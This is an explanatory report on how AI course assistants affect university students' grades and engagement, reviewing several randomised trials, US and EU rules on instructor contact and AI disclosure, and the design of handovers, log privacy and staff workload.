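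In *Same researcher, opposite results* (2026), the education journalist Jill Barshay describes about 6,000 middle-school students in Arizona who had access to a maths practice website with an AI tutor. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher on an end-of-year test than similar students who used it less or not at all. Barshay points out that the students who used it more might have been more motivated and done better anyway.

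Random assignment avoids this problem, as long as researchers compare everyone who was offered the assistant, including those who never opened it, with everyone who was not.

Trials usually report effects in SD:

effect = (average with the assistant − average without it) / SD of the scores

If exam scores have an SD of 16 points, an effect of 0.2 SD is about three points, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 58th percentile. For comparison, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) cites a median gain of 0.10 SD in randomised trials in schools and an average gain of 0.47 SD from active learning in university science courses.

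### The University of Maryland trial

A trial at the University of Maryland found the largest losses. The university had developed a course assistant and planned to offer it to all 40,000 of its students, but the provost first asked the education researcher Jing Liu to study it, Barshay reports. Liu, Sweet and colleagues describe the trial in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. It ran in fall 2025 with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors, in courses across science and engineering, social sciences, humanities and education.

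The instructors volunteered. According to the University of Maryland's *AI Pilot Research Study*, at least two instructors of the same course had to agree to take part. The researchers grouped instructors who taught identical or similar courses and randomly chose 15 of the 30 to add the assistant to their classes. The other 15 taught as usual.

The assistant used OpenAI's GPT-4o and retrieved passages from materials the instructor had selected, which could include lecture recordings. Students reached it through the LMS. It answered questions directly by default, but instructors could switch it to a tutoring mode that guided students towards an answer.

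Among sections of the same course, access to the assistant had these estimated effects:

| Outcome | Effect of access |
|---|---|
| Final course grade | −0.37 SD |
| Page views on the course site | −0.37 SD |
| Days active on the course site | −0.51 SD |
| Recorded participation in online activities | −0.90 SD |

A loss of 0.37 SD would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. Across all courses, including those matched only with similar courses, the loss in grades was 0.29 SD. Its p-value was reported as below 0.10, but not as below the usual threshold of 0.05. The effects on homework scores were null or negative.

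A fall in page views could be harmless if students ask the assistant for due dates instead of opening the syllabus. The fall in participation is more worrying, because that measure includes discussion responses, assignment submissions and quizzes. A student who skips these misses practice and feedback that the assistant's answers do not replace.

Liu and colleagues estimated that grades fell more than twice as much for first-generation students, whose parents did not complete a degree, as for other students. They found little other evidence that effects differed between groups. Because they compared several groups, the difference for first-generation students could be due to chance, but a university should check for it before offering an assistant to everyone.

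About 73.8% of students' requests to the assistant were for information, explanations or solutions, 11.3% were about practice or test preparation, and 0.7% were for feedback on their own work. Asking for explanations can help students learn, so these categories don't show how many students were avoiding effort.

In the survey, students who used the assistant were more likely than non-users in the same classes to report asking instructors fewer questions about course content, and to report sending fewer emails or LMS messages. However, students chose whether to use the assistant, and those who rarely approach instructors may prefer a chatbot, so this comparison does not show that the assistant reduced contact.

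### A large loss from an assistant few students used

Brendan Bartanen, an education professor, argues in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (2026) that the Maryland results are hard to believe. He quotes the full paper's finding that only about 15% of students with access ever used the assistant. About 40% of those users had just one session, and use was concentrated in one or two science and engineering courses.

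If the assistant affected only the 15% of students who used it, an average fall of 0.29 SD across all students would require a fall of about 1.9 SD among users (0.29 / 0.15). That is enough to move a student from the middle of the class into the bottom 3%. The fall in participation was about as large across all courses as among matched sections, and it would require a fall of about 6 SD among users, which is not credible.

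The University of Maryland's *Fall 2025 AI Research Study* adds that the findings held even for students who had access to the assistant but did not use it. Either its availability affected students who never used it, or the two groups of classes differed for unrelated reasons. For example, instructors with the assistant might have posted fewer reminders because they expected it to answer questions. An official chatbot might also have encouraged students to use ChatGPT for their coursework. Liu and colleagues argue that readers should consider the wider use of AI at the university when interpreting the results.

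The small number of instructors makes an unrelated difference plausible. Students in one class share an instructor, so their results tend to be alike and provide less information than the results of unrelated students. The equivalent number of unrelated students is roughly:

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the total number of students, m is the number per instructor and ρ is the share of the variation in results that lies between instructors. Maryland had about 79 students per instructor. If 10% of the variation in grades lay between instructors, the 2,379 students would provide as much information as about 270 independent ones. The share could be much higher for participation, because instructors decide how many quizzes and discussions to set. At 50%, the equivalent number would be about 60.

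Comparing instructors of the same course removes some of this variation but leaves fewer instructors, so a few who marked strictly or set little online work could have shifted the averages. Final grades make this problem worse, because each instructor may weigh exams, homework and participation differently.

The trial therefore gives good reason to monitor grades and participation, but only weak evidence that using the assistant harmed students. In its summary, the October 2026 working paper *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* suggests that an assistant may "displace" engagement with existing activities. The summary of another version says "reduce", which fits the evidence better, because most students did not use the assistant and so could not have replaced other activities with it.

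It is also uncertain how far the result applies to fully online courses. A campus student who visits the course site less may still attend lectures. In an asynchronous course, students take part mainly through the site, so the same fall in visits would mean much less contact with the course. But these students also need the site for almost everything, which could make such a large fall less likely.

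### Assistants that instructors designed for their own classes

Li and colleagues compared each class with its own past results to account for differences between instructors. Their trial included about 7,200 students in 55 classes at 19 universities, from spring 2025 to spring 2026. They grouped classes by subject and level, then randomly chose which would introduce AI immediately and which would wait at least one teaching term.

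Suppose the average exam score in a class that introduces AI rises from 70 to 75, while the average in a class that waits rises from 62 to 64. The estimated effect is three points (5 − 2), and the second instructor's harder exams don't change it. This method, called difference-in-differences, would have helped show whether the Maryland instructors already differed before the trial.

Exam scores rose by 0.32 SD (95% uncertainty range 0.06–0.59) in the analysis of individual students and by 0.26 SD (0.02–0.51) in the analysis of class averages. Both ranges are wide. All the exams were supervised and in person, so students could not use AI while taking them.

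The researchers found no significant change in engagement. They estimated a change of −0.07 SD for individual students, with a range from −0.35 to +0.20 SD. That range rules out a fall as large as Maryland's on the measures they used, but those measures varied from attendance to time spent on the LMS.

Instructors in the trial built 33 types of AI tool or activity, including coaching chatbots, exam practice, simulations and role-play. In 25 classes, AI tools helped students find materials and handle course logistics, which is closest to what Jill Watson does. Most classes combined several uses, and the trial was too small to show which ones helped.

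Li and colleagues attribute the gain to instructors designing tools for their own students. That explanation is plausible, but no class in the trial received a centrally designed assistant, so they could not test it directly. Instructors may also put more effort into teaching during a term when they introduce a tool they designed.

Some exclusions could also have affected the result. The researchers left out ten class-terms because students might have used AI in the exams, a rule they had not set in advance. They also dropped two class-terms from the main analysis because the instructors had not properly introduced their tools. One of these instructors had found that the AI's answers were not accurate enough. Other analyses that included these two class-terms gave similar results.

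Six of the 25 instructors interviewed mentioned changes in how students used human support, and one reported fewer emails about logistics and fewer visits to office hours. One student said an advantage was not having to attend office hours for every tiny question. These comments don't show whether students lost useful contact with staff or only avoided contact they didn't need.

### Trials that found no difference

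Not every trial found an effect. *AI Tutors in Higher Education*, a 2026 journal article by Thoeni and Fryer, reports that a term-long trial of a RAG assistant found no significant effect on students' interest, confidence in their ability, engagement or achievement. The trial involved about 450 undergraduates, some studying in person and others in an asynchronous online course.

If half the students had the assistant, a simple comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.26 SD. The trial could have missed a gain of 0.2 SD, but would probably have detected a loss in achievement as large as the 0.37 SD at Maryland. For the online students alone, who numbered about 225, an effect would have to be 0.37 SD to have the same chance of being detected.

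*Interact more, learn more?* describes a randomised trial in an introductory marketing course. Students with a RAG assistant did not differ significantly from students without one in interest, confidence or learning. Among students with access, those who used the assistant more did no better than those who used it less. Online students and students with jobs used it less than others. This is discouraging for online courses, because an assistant available at any hour should most help students who have jobs and study online.

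These two trials may not be independent. Both measured interest, confidence and achievement, and both included in-person and online students. Another marketing-course experiment, *GenAI tutors in higher education*, measured the same three outcomes and, according to its summary, belongs to "a series of studies". It is unclear from the summaries whether any students appear in more than one of these experiments. Until that is known, it is safer to treat the null results as one body of evidence than as several separate confirmations.

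The Jill Watson experiment is also weak evidence about learning. About 66% of students in the section with the assistant earned an A, versus about 62% in the section without it. Georgia Tech's researchers are rightly cautious about this difference. With 300 students in each section, its 95% confidence interval would run from about four percentage points fewer A grades with the assistant to 12 more. Letter grades are also a coarse measure of learning in a class where most students get an A.

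### Guidance on how to use the assistant

*Guidance Over Adoption* (Gallegos, 2026) separates the effect of using an assistant more from the effect of using it differently. It describes two experiments in an econometrics course with 384 students in seven sections at a selective university in Chile. All the students could use a custom version of ChatGPT that Gallegos had built from ten semesters of lecture notes, problem sets, exams and solutions.

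Gallegos says he "trained" the assistant on these materials but does not describe how it used them. Custom versions of ChatGPT normally search the files their builder uploads, so this one probably used retrieval. The paper does not report whether the assistant's answers were grounded in the materials.

Before the midterm, he randomly chose a third of the students to receive three emails encouraging them to try the assistant. Before the final exam, he drew lots again and sent half the students three emails about how to study with it. These emails contained prompts to copy and paste:

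1. The first told the assistant to act as a tutor, withhold the final answer, ask three diagnostic questions and guide the student step by step.
2. The next asked for five practice questions without solutions, so that the student could answer them and receive corrections.
3. The last asked the assistant to solve an exercise, check its own solution and point out which part might be wrong.

| | Encouragement before the midterm | Guidance before the final exam |
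|---|---|---|
| Students analysed | 303 | 289 |
| Used the assistant without the emails | 51% | 49% |
| Increase in use | 11 percentage points | 11 percentage points |
| Change in perceived usefulness (0 to 10) | +0.5, not significant | +1.4 |
| Change in exam grade | +0.05 SD, not significant | +0.22 SD |

Gallegos's summary rounds the gain from guidance to 0.21 SD. The guidance emails also raised the share of students who passed the final exam by about 13 percentage points, from 65%. Business students took a two-part exam, and their scores rose by five points on the open questions but hardly changed on the multiple-choice ones, which fits the emails' emphasis on step-by-step reasoning.

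The emails increased use by the same amount in both experiments, which suggests that how students used the assistant mattered. Students who received guidance were about 10 percentage points more likely to report using the assistant mainly as a tutor, although their average score for tutor-style use did not change significantly.

However, the two effects on exam grades may not differ. The uncertainty range for encouragement, about −0.17 to +0.28 SD, includes the gain from guidance. The gap between the two estimates is 0.17 SD, with a range from −0.14 to +0.47 SD if they are independent. The experiments also took place before different exams, and students had more reason to study for the final.

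The guidance emails might also have helped students in ways unrelated to the course assistant. About 95% of students who didn't get the emails already used some AI tool for studying, and the prompts in the emails would work in any such tool. The emails also came from the course coordinators and named topics such as Probit and Logit models, which students may have taken as hints about the exam. A better test would be to send everyone the same list of topics and give the prompts to only half the students.

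About 35% of students who were not sent the guidance reported seeing it anyway, partly because classmates had passed it on. Gallegos estimates that students who saw the guidance because of the emails gained 0.39 SD. This is large for three emails in two days but believable, unlike the 1.9 SD that the same reasoning implies for Maryland.

### An assistant in a supervised study session

*AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment in Berlin in which students had little opportunity to replace other study with the assistant. The 334 university students had 25 minutes to prepare for a test on a seven-page textbook excerpt. The assistant used GPT-4 and retrieved passages from the course text. Students then answered 25 multiple-choice questions without the text or the assistant, earning €0.25 for each correct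 answer.

The researchers randomly assigned students to study with the text alone, with the assistant throughout, or with the assistant only after ten minutes of reading. On average, students with access to the assistant scored 0.23 SD higher than those with the text alone. The difference was 0.34 SD for students who had the assistant throughout and 0.13 SD for those who had to read first, but the latter was not statistically significant.

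Fischer and colleagues had expected the opposite, because early access might tempt students to skip the reading. Instead, students with continuous access gradually asked more questions as they read, while those who had to wait sent a burst of long prompts as soon as the chat opened. The difference of 0.21 SD narrowly missed the usual significance threshold (p = 0.066), so it casts doubt on the benefit of forced waiting but doesn't prove that waiting does harm.

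The gains were concentrated among students who initially knew less and those who reported less procrastination and distraction. A student who tends to procrastinate has far more ways to do so in a real course than in a laboratory cubicle with no internet access. The experiment also tested memory within minutes of studying, so it does not show whether the gain would last until a final exam.

### A chatbot that writes first

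Most course assistants respond only to questions, but a chatbot at Georgia State University also sent students unprompted messages about their coursework. Campus Technology's *Virtual TA Boosts Student Success at Georgia State University* (2022) lists deadline reminders, feedback on progress, practice quizzes, encouragement and information about campus support. A weekly message gave upcoming due dates and an estimated time for each task.

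Meyer, Page and colleagues report in *Let's Chat* that messages from a chatbot raised final grades in large undergraduate courses and increased students' use of academic support such as tutoring. The chatbot was not a RAG assistant and did not use generative AI, so better explanations of the subject cannot account for its benefits.

This system and Maryland's could affect contact in opposite directions. A student who asks a chatbot about a due date has no reason to contact anyone else, while a message that reminds the student of a quiz or points to a tutor can lead to more contact with the course. According to *An AI Teaching Assistant Boosted College Students' Success* (Sparks, 2023), large lecture classes make it hard for instructors to provide the connection and support that help students from underrepresented groups succeed.

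### What could explain the different results

The trials tested different ways of bringing an assistant into a course, as well as different assistants.

| Trial | How students came to use it | Effect on grades or exams |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland | Instructors switched it on, and about 15% of students used it | −0.29 to −0.37 SD |
| 19 universities | Instructors designed AI tools and activities for their classes | +0.26 to +0.32 SD |
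| 450 undergraduates | Students had access for a term, on campus or online | No significant difference |
| Chile, encouragement | Emails advertised the assistant | No significant difference |
| Chile, guidance | Emails gave students prompts for studying | +0.22 SD |
| Berlin | Students could use it in a 25-minute study session | +0.23 SD |
| Georgia State | The chatbot sent messages first | Higher final grades |

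An assistant might help students when it adds to their studying and harm them when it replaces some of it. The Berlin result fits this explanation, since students had to spend the full 25 minutes preparing. In Chile, students who received guidance rated the assistant more useful but course readings and lab sessions less useful, which suggests that the assistant replaced some studying even where exam scores rose. Replacement cannot explain most of the Maryland loss, though, because most students there had not used the assistant.

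The way an assistant responds probably matters too. Bartanen notes that only two Maryland instructors had tutoring mode on at the end of the term. Most instructors in the 19-university trial, by contrast, required students to try a problem or explain their reasoning before getting an answer. Fischer and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Bastani and colleagues in high-school mathematics. Students who practised with plain GPT-4 did worse on a later exam without it, but the harm disappeared when the system encouraged them to work through problems. That experiment tested the effect of how an assistant responds more directly than any comparison between universities can.

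Guidance for students is the easiest of these ideas to test, since it takes only a few emails. Maryland also provided guides for students, but a link to a guide is easier to ignore than a reminder that arrives two days before an exam. In the 19-university trial, 11% of students who suggested improvements asked for more guidance on using the AI.

An assistant that waits for questions can directly help only students who know they need help and remember that it exists. Even in Chile, a third of the students who did not receive encouragement emails still did not know about the assistant by the midterm. But having the assistant start more exchanges would not necessarily improve learning, as the encouragement emails showed.

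Students in the comparison group can often use ChatGPT, as they could in the Jill Watson experiment. A course assistant that mostly explains textbook concepts might therefore show no effect even if students learn from it, because the comparison group can get similar explanations from ChatGPT. A course assistant has a clearer advantage over ChatGPT on questions about deadlines and course rules, but correct answers to those may do little for exam scores.

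Subject and location could account for some of the remaining differences. The 19-university trial covered mainly applied science, technology and mathematics. *Not All Students Engage Alike* (2026) notes that earlier research on how students use such assistants mostly covered a few courses in these fields at single institutions. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI Tutoring in Tertiary Education*, a registered trial by Hermes and Isphording in an online degree setting, may provide more evidence about online students. It uses university records to compare students' progress and grades, and is due to end in December 2026.

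### Measuring learning and contact in a new course

A builder who cannot withhold the assistant from anyone can still run an experiment like the one in Chile. A random half of the students would receive advice on using the assistant, and everyone would take the same supervised exam. Staff should mark the exam without knowing who received the advice. The builder would then compare the scores of the two halves, counting students who ignored the advice in the half that received it.

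The builder can test advice this way in one class, but needs several classes to test how the assistant's presence affects the instructor. For that trial, the builder should collect exam results from earlier terms and assign whole classes at random. Adding classes and instructors will improve the trial more than adding students to the same few classes.

The LMS and staff records can show whether contact changed, provided the builder separates different kinds of contact:

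| Kind of contact | What a fall could mean |
|---|---|
| Views of the syllabus and schedule | Students get the same information from the assistant |
| Emails to staff about logistics | The staff have fewer routine questions to answer |
| Questions to staff about the subject | Students get explanations from the assistant, or have stopped asking |
| Forum replies to classmates | Students have less contact with each other |
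| Quizzes and assignments submitted | Students are doing less of the course |

Falls in the first two rows may be what the assistant was meant to achieve. A fall in the last row needs attention even if students are happy with the assistant. The builder should count submissions as a share of the work each instructor set, because a class with five quizzes will otherwise show less participation than one with ten. The builder should also compare forum replies with those in other classes during the same weeks, because activity rises before deadlines and exams with or without an assistant.

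## Dividing the work between the assistant and the teacher

If the assistant answers questions well and students who need a person can still reach one, a fall in questions to staff does no harm. The builder and the instructor therefore have to agree, before the course starts, which questions the assistant will pass on and who will answer them. In the United States, colleges must also satisfy a federal rule on contact between students and instructors, and an assistant's answers do not count towards it.

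### Choosing which questions go to a person

The assistant suits questions whose answers are in the approved materials and are the same for every student, such as those about due dates, submission rules and textbook concepts. It also suits questions students are embarrassed to ask a person, as Katie Shilton, who teaches technology ethics at the University of Maryland, points out in GBH News' *With AI common on campus, some educators are leaning in* (2025).

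A person should take over when the answer depends on the student's circumstances or when someone has to make a decision. The reply times below are suggestions, and a course should promise only reply times its staff can meet.

| What the student raises | What the assistant does | Who takes over | Reply due |
|---|---|---|---|
| A due date, course rule or concept | Answers and cites the source | Nobody, unless the student asks | – |
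| A question the assistant refused | Offers to forward it | A teaching assistant | One working day |
| An extension | Quotes the policy without predicting the decision | The instructor | One working day |
| A disputed grade | Explains how to appeal | The person who marked the work, then the instructor | Three working days |
| Distress | Gives emergency and counselling contacts at once | Trained support staff | The same day, or immediately if someone may be in danger |

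Students take personal problems to chatbots. HEPI's *When students turn to AI for wellbeing support* (2026), a post from a British higher education think tank, argues that universities "must rediscover how to be human" in response. A course assistant can easily mishandle such a message because it doesn't look like a course question. For example, Jill Watson's fixed request to rephrase would be a terrible reply to "I can't cope with this any more."

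The software should therefore check for distress before it sorts the question, and the builder should test that check with indirect wording. The check will sometimes flag remarks such as "this assignment is killing me", but showing support contacts to a student who doesn't need them does little harm.

### How a handover should work

When Jill Watson could not find a grading rubric, it suggested asking the instructor. That is honest, but the student then has to find the right person and explain the problem again. A better handover would work like this:

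1. The assistant tells the student that it cannot settle the question and offers to send it to a member of staff.
2. The student sees the message before it goes and can edit it. It contains the question, the assistant's reply, the pages the search found, and the student's name and section. The rest of the conversation stays private unless the student adds it.
3. The software assigns the request to one person and tells the student who has it and when to expect a reply.
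4. If that person has not replied in time, the request moves to the instructor.
5. If the answer applies to the whole class, staff add it to the approved materials.

A request for an extension sent on Friday night may not be answered until Monday, after the deadline has passed. The instructor can suspend the late penalty from when the student sends the request until someone answers it. In an emergency, the assistant should give contacts that are available at that hour, and it should never imply that staff are watching the chat if they aren't.

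### The US rule on contact with instructors

US law separates distance education from correspondence courses, in which a college sends out materials and students mostly work alone. According to WCET, a US organisation for digital learning in higher education, a college loses access to federal student aid if more than half of its courses are correspondence courses or more than half of its students take them. The distinction goes back to past abuses. A commenter on the rule told the Department of Education that only about 10.7% of the veterans who used the 1944 GI Bill for correspondence courses completed their programmes.

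An online course counts as distance education only if it supports "regular and substantive interaction" between students and instructors, either live or at different times. eCFR's *§ 600.2 Definitions*, the online text of the regulation (34 CFR 600.2), defines the terms as follows:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Instructor | An individual who is responsible for delivering course content and meets the qualifications set by the college's accreditor, the agency that judges its quality |
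| Substantive interaction | Engaging students in teaching, learning and assessment, including at least two of the five activities listed below |
| Regular interaction | Opportunities for substantive interaction on a predictable schedule, in proportion to the course's length and content, plus monitoring of each student's engagement and success |

The qualifying activities are:

- direct instruction
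- assessing coursework or giving feedback on it
- giving information or answering questions about the course content
- facilitating a group discussion of the content
- other instructional activities that the accreditor approves.

An instructor must contact a student promptly and proactively when monitoring shows a need, and must also respond when a student asks for help.

Two of the Department's explanations matter especially for a course with an assistant. In 2022 it told WCET that "direct instruction" means live teaching, so a recorded lecture does not qualify. *Distance Education and Innovation* (2020) explains that contact started by students does not count as regular interaction. The Department published the current definition in that Federal Register document. Scheduled office hours do count, even if nobody comes. A course that relies entirely on students to start contact is a correspondence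 course.

### Why the assistant's answers do not count

During the 2020 rulemaking, someone asked whether a college could meet the requirement with software that assessed students and answered their questions. The Department replied that only qualified individuals could meet it. It wrote that interactions with artificial intelligence count as "academic engagement" but not as interaction between students and instructors.

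Academic engagement is a broad term for active participation in the course, such as submitting an assignment, taking an exam or using an interactive tutorial, but not just logging in. According to the University of Michigan's *Academic Engagement and Attendance*, each week of instruction must offer at least one opportunity for it. When a student withdraws, the last date of engagement determines the official last day of attendance.

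A practice exercise with the assistant could therefore count as a student's academic engagement for the week, but not toward the required contact with an instructor. A question about a due date probably counts as neither, because it is not really participation in an instructional activity.

The University of Michigan applies the same reasoning to feedback. Automatic marking does not count as contact even if the instructor wrote the comments in advance, and neither does feedback from generative AI. An instructor can use both but has to add comments of their own.

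A college that gets this wrong may have to pay large fines or refund student aid, and in the worst cases it can lose eligibility for that aid. WCET advises colleges to state in their written policies that AI cannot replace contact with an instructor, and to train staff accordingly.

### Changes up to December 2026

The rule's requirements for contact appear to be unchanged. *Washington Update* (2025), from NAICU, an association of private colleges, reports that new regulations would amend the definition of distance education from 1 July 2026 and require colleges to report on their distance education. The University of Pittsburgh's *Definitions Related to Distance Education* defines a "distance education course" and uses the same wording on regular interaction as before.

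A further rule, released on 29 October 2026, overhauls accreditation from July 2027. The rule makes it easier for new accreditors to gain federal approval, according to *Final accreditation rule sets the stage for system overhaul* (Spitalniak, 2026). This could matter indirectly, because accreditors decide who is qualified to teach and which other activities count. However, the regulation still defines an instructor as an individual, so an accreditor could not simply approve a chatbot as an instructor.

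*Trump Administration Scraps Biden-Era Guidance on AI Bias in Schools* (Klein, 2026) reports that the Department also withdrew more than 100 guidance documents in early December, including one on AI bias. Withdrawing guidance does not change a regulation, but a college that relies on a separate guidance letter about instructor contact should check whether that letter was withdrawn.

### An example: a 14-week course

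Suppose a three-credit online course lasts 14 weeks, and the assistant answers nine out of ten questions about its content. None of those answers counts towards the rule. The Department sets no minimum number of contacts, but the University of Michigan suggests about one opportunity a week, started by the instructor, for a typical course of this size. The instructor could meet the rule with this plan:

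| When | What the instructor does | What it satisfies |
|---|---|---|
| Before week 1 | Puts the dates of the activities below in the syllabus | Predictable schedule |
| Every Monday | Opens a discussion of the week's topic and replies to posts by Thursday | Group discussion |
| Weeks 3, 6, 9 and 12 | Collects an assignment and returns written comments within a week | Feedback |
| Every Friday | Checks submissions and quiz scores, then writes to students who are falling behind | Monitoring and proactive contact |
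| When a student asks | Replies to requests for help, including those the assistant forwards | Response on request |

The discussions provide 14 scheduled opportunities, and the comments supply the second kind of activity. The University of Michigan considers it enough for one of the two kinds to be regular, while WCET expects evidence that the course used both regularly. This plan satisfies both interpretations. If the college shortened the course to seven weeks, the instructor would need about two opportunities a week.

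Adding an assistant can also put a course's compliance at risk. Suppose the instructor used to meet the rule by commenting on assignments and answering questions in a weekly forum thread. If the assistant takes over the thread, students get faster answers, but the course has only one qualifying activity left. The instructor could replace the thread with a scheduled live session on the questions students asked the assistant most often.

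Someone qualified has to carry out the plan. Accreditors decide whether a human teaching assistant counts as an instructor, so a college should ask them before relying on an assistant for the weekly discussions.

### Laws on human instructors and disclosure

California has a more direct rule for its community colleges. Assembly Bill 2370, which became law in 2024 and took effect in January 2025, requires a course's instructor of record to be a person who meets the state's minimum qualifications for faculty. A course assistant can answer students' questions but cannot be the instructor of record. The colleges have still asked the state for $195 million for AI in the 2027–28 budget (Spitalniak, 2026, *California Community Colleges wants AI funded to tune of $195M*).

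In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of AI assistants that interact directly with students to make sure students know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious from the context. The Act set this duty to start on 2 August 2026. The European Commission has since proposed changes to parts of the Act's timetable, so a university should confirm which date applies to its system.

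A university that builds an assistant and runs it under its own name may itself be the provider. A clear label at the start of the chat is the simplest way to comply. If staff can take over the same chat, the software should also show when they have done so.

### Using question logs without exposing students

An instructor can use the assistant's logs to see what the class finds difficult while there is still time to help. If 30 students ask what to submit for Project 2, the instructions are probably unclear. The instructor can rewrite them, tell the whole class what has changed and see whether the questions stop. If students are confused about a concept, the instructor can cover it in the next discussion or live session.

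None of this requires students' names. Information Age's *Macquarie Uni denies swapping in-person classes with AI* (2026) describes Virtual Peer, an assistant that Macquarie University in Sydney created with Microsoft. Teachers can read anonymised versions of its chat logs. Virtual Peer answered almost 80,000 questions in 2025 and nearly as many in the first half of 2026.

An instructor cannot tell from anonymised logs which student needs help, but the US rule doesn't require anyone to read named chats. The Department accepts monitoring based on assignments, exams, participation or activity on the course site, and does not require special tracking software. An instructor can write to a student who has missed two quizzes without knowing what that student asked the assistant. Students can also choose to share their conversations with the instructor.

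Even with the name removed, a message about working night shifts at the local hospital may identify the student who wrote it in a class of 25. Instead of showing the instructor such messages, the software can give a weekly count of questions by topic and leave out topics raised by fewer than five students. Reviewers who check the assistant's accuracy need full exchanges, but someone should remove identifying details first.

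At US colleges, conversations linked to a named student may be education records under FERPA, the federal student privacy law. If so, staff would generally need the student's consent or a legitimate educational reason to see them. In any country, students should know before their first question what the software saves, who can read it and when the college will delete it. Instructors should also promise not to use the questions in grading, or students may stop asking questions they find embarrassing.

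### The rebuilt course at Miami University

In September 2026, Matt Cobabe, a professor at Miami University in Ohio, rebuilt an accounting course after students complained about its chatbot. According to The Miami Student's *Miami University professor alters course after backlash about AI chatbot* (2026), the chatbot simulated a fictional company's data for use in assignments, so this was not a failure of a course assistant. Cobabe wanted students to apply accounting concepts without having to do the data analysis themselves.

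Students in every section of the introductory course raised concerns with the business school. One told the newspaper that he could get a perfect score by having the chatbot complete the assignment, but learned nothing. Cobabe concluded that the chatbot was too complex for an introductory class and replaced it with packets of assignments. The same student said the change made him feel more engaged "because it feels like he's engaged".

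Cobabe kept a second chatbot, Explain it Back, which leaves the explaining to students and asks follow-up questions as they talk it through a problem. Another student called it one of the things that worked. The article quotes only two students, so it does not show how the whole class felt or whether anyone learned more after the change. But a course assistant could also cause the problem it describes, by taking over work that students need to do themselves, as the first chatbot did.

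### Whether saved time goes to students

Supporters expect an assistant to give teachers more time for students. An earlier version of *Let's Chat*, by Meyer, Page and colleagues, says AI can reduce the time instructors spend on common questions so that they can help the students who need it most.

Western Governors University (WGU), a large online university, credits its assistant, AVA, with increasing students' contact with instructors. It reports that students who use AVA are 1.8 times more likely to contact an instructor during working hours. WGU's explanation is that students who get past an obstacle late at night come back the next day with better questions.

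WGU does not mention assigning students at random, so the figure may only mean that students who seek help use every source of it. At the University of Maryland, by contrast, users reported less contact with instructors, but that comparison has the same weakness. *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the university is still holding off on a wider release. Even if WGU's explanation is right, calls that students start would not satisfy the US rule's requirement for scheduled contact.

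Critics expect colleges to use the saved time to employ fewer teachers. *The AI College* (2026), from the US think tank New America, describes Maestro University as a for-profit school that used a chatbot in place of instructors. It also reports potential legal violations and widespread frustration among students.

Macquarie's case is less clear. In September 2026, *The Guardian* reported that the university had replaced in-person psychology classes with a chatbot, quizzes and optional online tutorials. Macquarie denied this, saying that Virtual Peer was optional and that students could still take the units in person. *The Guardian* then removed the suggestion of a direct swap. On the day of the report, thousands of University of Sydney staff went on strike over pay, workloads and job security, and also demanded protections against AI.

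The laws described above do not settle this disagreement. The US rule stops a college from making software the only teacher in an aid-eligible online course, and California's law requires a qualified person to be in charge. But the US definition sets no maximum number of students per instructor, so a college could ask someone who runs discussions for 60 students to do the same for 300. It would then be harder to contact struggling students promptly, as required, but the Department judges what "promptly" means case by case.

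Published measurements of staff time are hard to find. WGU reports how likely students are to make contact but not how many hours staff work, and Meyer and colleagues' summary gives no figure for the time saved. An assistant also creates work. Bryer, Mata and colleagues (2025) interviewed the team behind a simple technology-based programme to support college students and found that faculty and staff had to set up new communication channels and new roles.

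An assistant saves staff time only if it answers enough questions to offset the work of maintaining it. At Trinity College Dublin, O'Regan and Kokaram updated their assistant's materials two to four times a week, at about an hour each time. If a routine question takes staff three minutes to answer, the assistant must handle roughly 40 to 80 such questions a week to make up for the updates alone. Staff also have to review its replies and take over when it makes mistakes, which would raise that number. A large course may easily have that many routine questions, but a seminar of 20 students probably won't.

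Staff can measure the actual change in their workload by recording their hours for two ordinary weeks before the launch and two comparable weeks in the next term. They should record separately the time spent on routine answers, upkeep of the assistant, handovers and contact with students that they started themselves. If routine answers take less time but staff-initiated contact does not increase, the saved time has not gone to students. The department should therefore agree in writing, before the launch, how staff will use any hours they save.
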